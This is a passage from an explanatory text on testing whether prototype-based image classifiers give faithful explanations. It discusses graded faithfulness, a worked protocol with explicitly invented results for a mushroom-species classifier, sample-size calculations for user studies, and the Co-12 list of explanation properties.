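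A classifier's score can be an exact sum of similarities that nobody can interpret. A display might correctly show that the head in an image added 3.9 points and that deleting its prototype would remove them, but not whether the network matched the head on its shape, its brightness or traces of compression. Recomputing the score and deleting prototypes check the sum, while swaps and planted shortcuts test what the encoder responds to. Only tests with people can show whether the explanation is usable.

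Real networks can also do well on one test and badly on another. Turbé and colleagues measured how reliably prototypes landed on the same part of an artificial bird. PIP-Net scored a perfect 1.00 on this measure and 0.00 for contrastivity, whereas ProtoViT scored 0.00 and 0.92. In ProtoQuant, calculated changes outside the marked region lowered one version's similarity scores by only 0.07%. But on average, only about 47% of a prototype's ten closest patches showed the same part of a bird, so a match can be very stable and still hard to understand.

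### How faithful is faithful enough?

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so someone who looks hard enough will usually find an input for which the explanation is wrong. Rejecting explanations over a single counterexample would rule out almost all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between models and tasks, or between kinds of input to the same model.

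Jacovi and Goldberg say that models described as inherently interpretable should face the same tests as post-hoc explanations. The results for ProtoPNet support this view. In their original experiments, with their own version of the code, Opłatek and colleagues found a correctness of 0.73 with one encoder and 0.48, about the level of chance, with another. Contrastivity was 0.50 with the first encoder and 0.80 with the second. The claim that ProtoPNet is faithful "by design" can't account for these differences.

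They also warn against judging faithfulness by how good an explanation looks to people, who don't know how the model reached its answer. In a study by Kim and colleagues, for example, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

An average agreement score can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the displayed cases reproduce the network's label for 98% of 900 correct predictions but only 60% of 100 errors. The overall figure is 94.2%, yet the explanation is unreliable when the network is wrong, which is when a user most needs it. Rudin raised the same problem about post-hoc explanations. Reporting the score for errors separately doesn't remove the problem, but it tells users where to be careful.

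### A protocol for a mushroom classifier

Suppose a company sells a network that sorts photographs of mushrooms into 20 species, some of them deadly. The network scores each species by adding up the photograph's similarities to ten prototypes of that species. It then displays the five most important prototypes for each of the two highest-scoring species. The company claims that foragers can see why the network chose its label.

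An independent team freezes the network, sets aside 1,000 photographs and publishes its thresholds before testing. The results below are invented.

| Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from displayed cases | Same label for 95% of photographs, and for 90% of the network's errors | 97% and 92%: pass |
| Swap the top case for one that experts consider equivalent | Same label for 90% of photographs | 71%: fail |
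| Randomise the encoder | Average rank correlation between old and new similarity scores below 0.2 | 0.08: pass |
| Plant a ruler beside one species | At least 16 of 20 reviewers find it, and at most 2 of 20 suspect a clean copy | 18 and 1: pass |
| Plant faint compression in one species | The same | 2 and 1: fail |
| Train the same design on FunnyBirds | Correctness of 0.75 and contrastivity of 0.90 | 0.81 and 0.93: pass |
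| Have people predict the output | Significantly better than with random cases | 61% against 58%: fail |

In the last test, people see a photograph and choose which of two unnamed species the network picked. The network was right on half the photographs, and on the rest its second choice was the true species. A mushroom expert who always chooses the true species therefore scores 50%. One group sees no cases, another sees random cases of both species, and a third sees the network's own closest cases of both. Nobody sees the similarity scores, which would give away the answer.

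The team wants to be able to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size) at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4\right]}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

independent judgements. With only 99 per group, the chance of detecting the rise would be about 30%.

Judgements from the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives *m* judgements and the correlation between them is *r*, the team must multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs 732 judgements, or 74 people, which makes 222 people in all. The team should also use many different photographs, so that the result doesn't depend on a few easy ones.

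Suppose people score 50% without cases, 58% with random cases as a placebo, and 61% with the cases the network chose. If the company left out the placebo group, it could report a statistically significant gain of 11 points. But most of that gain came from seeing pictures of the two species. The network's choice of cases added only 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 10.

The network passed four of the seven tests, but the results shouldn't be added up into a single score. The company can say that its display shows cases that largely determine the label, and that the display can expose a visible fault such as a ruler. Because the network failed the swap, the compression test and the comparison with random cases, the company can't claim that foragers see why the network chose the label.

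### What the Co-12 list adds

The protocol covers only part of what makes a good explanation. The Co-12 list, from the 2022 survey by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, contains twelve properties of good explanations.

| Property | Meaning | Mushroom protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Describes what the model really does | Most of the tests |
| Completeness | Covers enough of the decision | Recomputation, FunnyBirds |
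| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Not tested |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Not tested |
| Contrastivity | Distinguishes one class from another | FunnyBirds |
| Covariate complexity | Uses features people can understand | Swap, in part |
| Compactness | Is short | Fixed at ten cases |
| Composition | Has a clear format | Not tested |
| Confidence | Reports how certain the model is | Not tested |
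| Context | Meets the needs of its users | Prediction by people, in part |
| Coherence | Agrees with what people already know | Left out |
| Controllability | Lets users interact with it or correct it | Not tested |

The list is useful for finding unanswered questions, such as whether a slightly different photograph of the same mushroom would produce completely different cases. But it covers good explanations in general, and even the gull program has many of the properties it lists. The protocol leaves out coherence because agreement with expectations can make a false story more convincing.

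Papers also use the names on the list for different measurements, so a high correctness score in *From Confusion to Clarity* doesn't mean the same thing as one in *FunnyBirds*.
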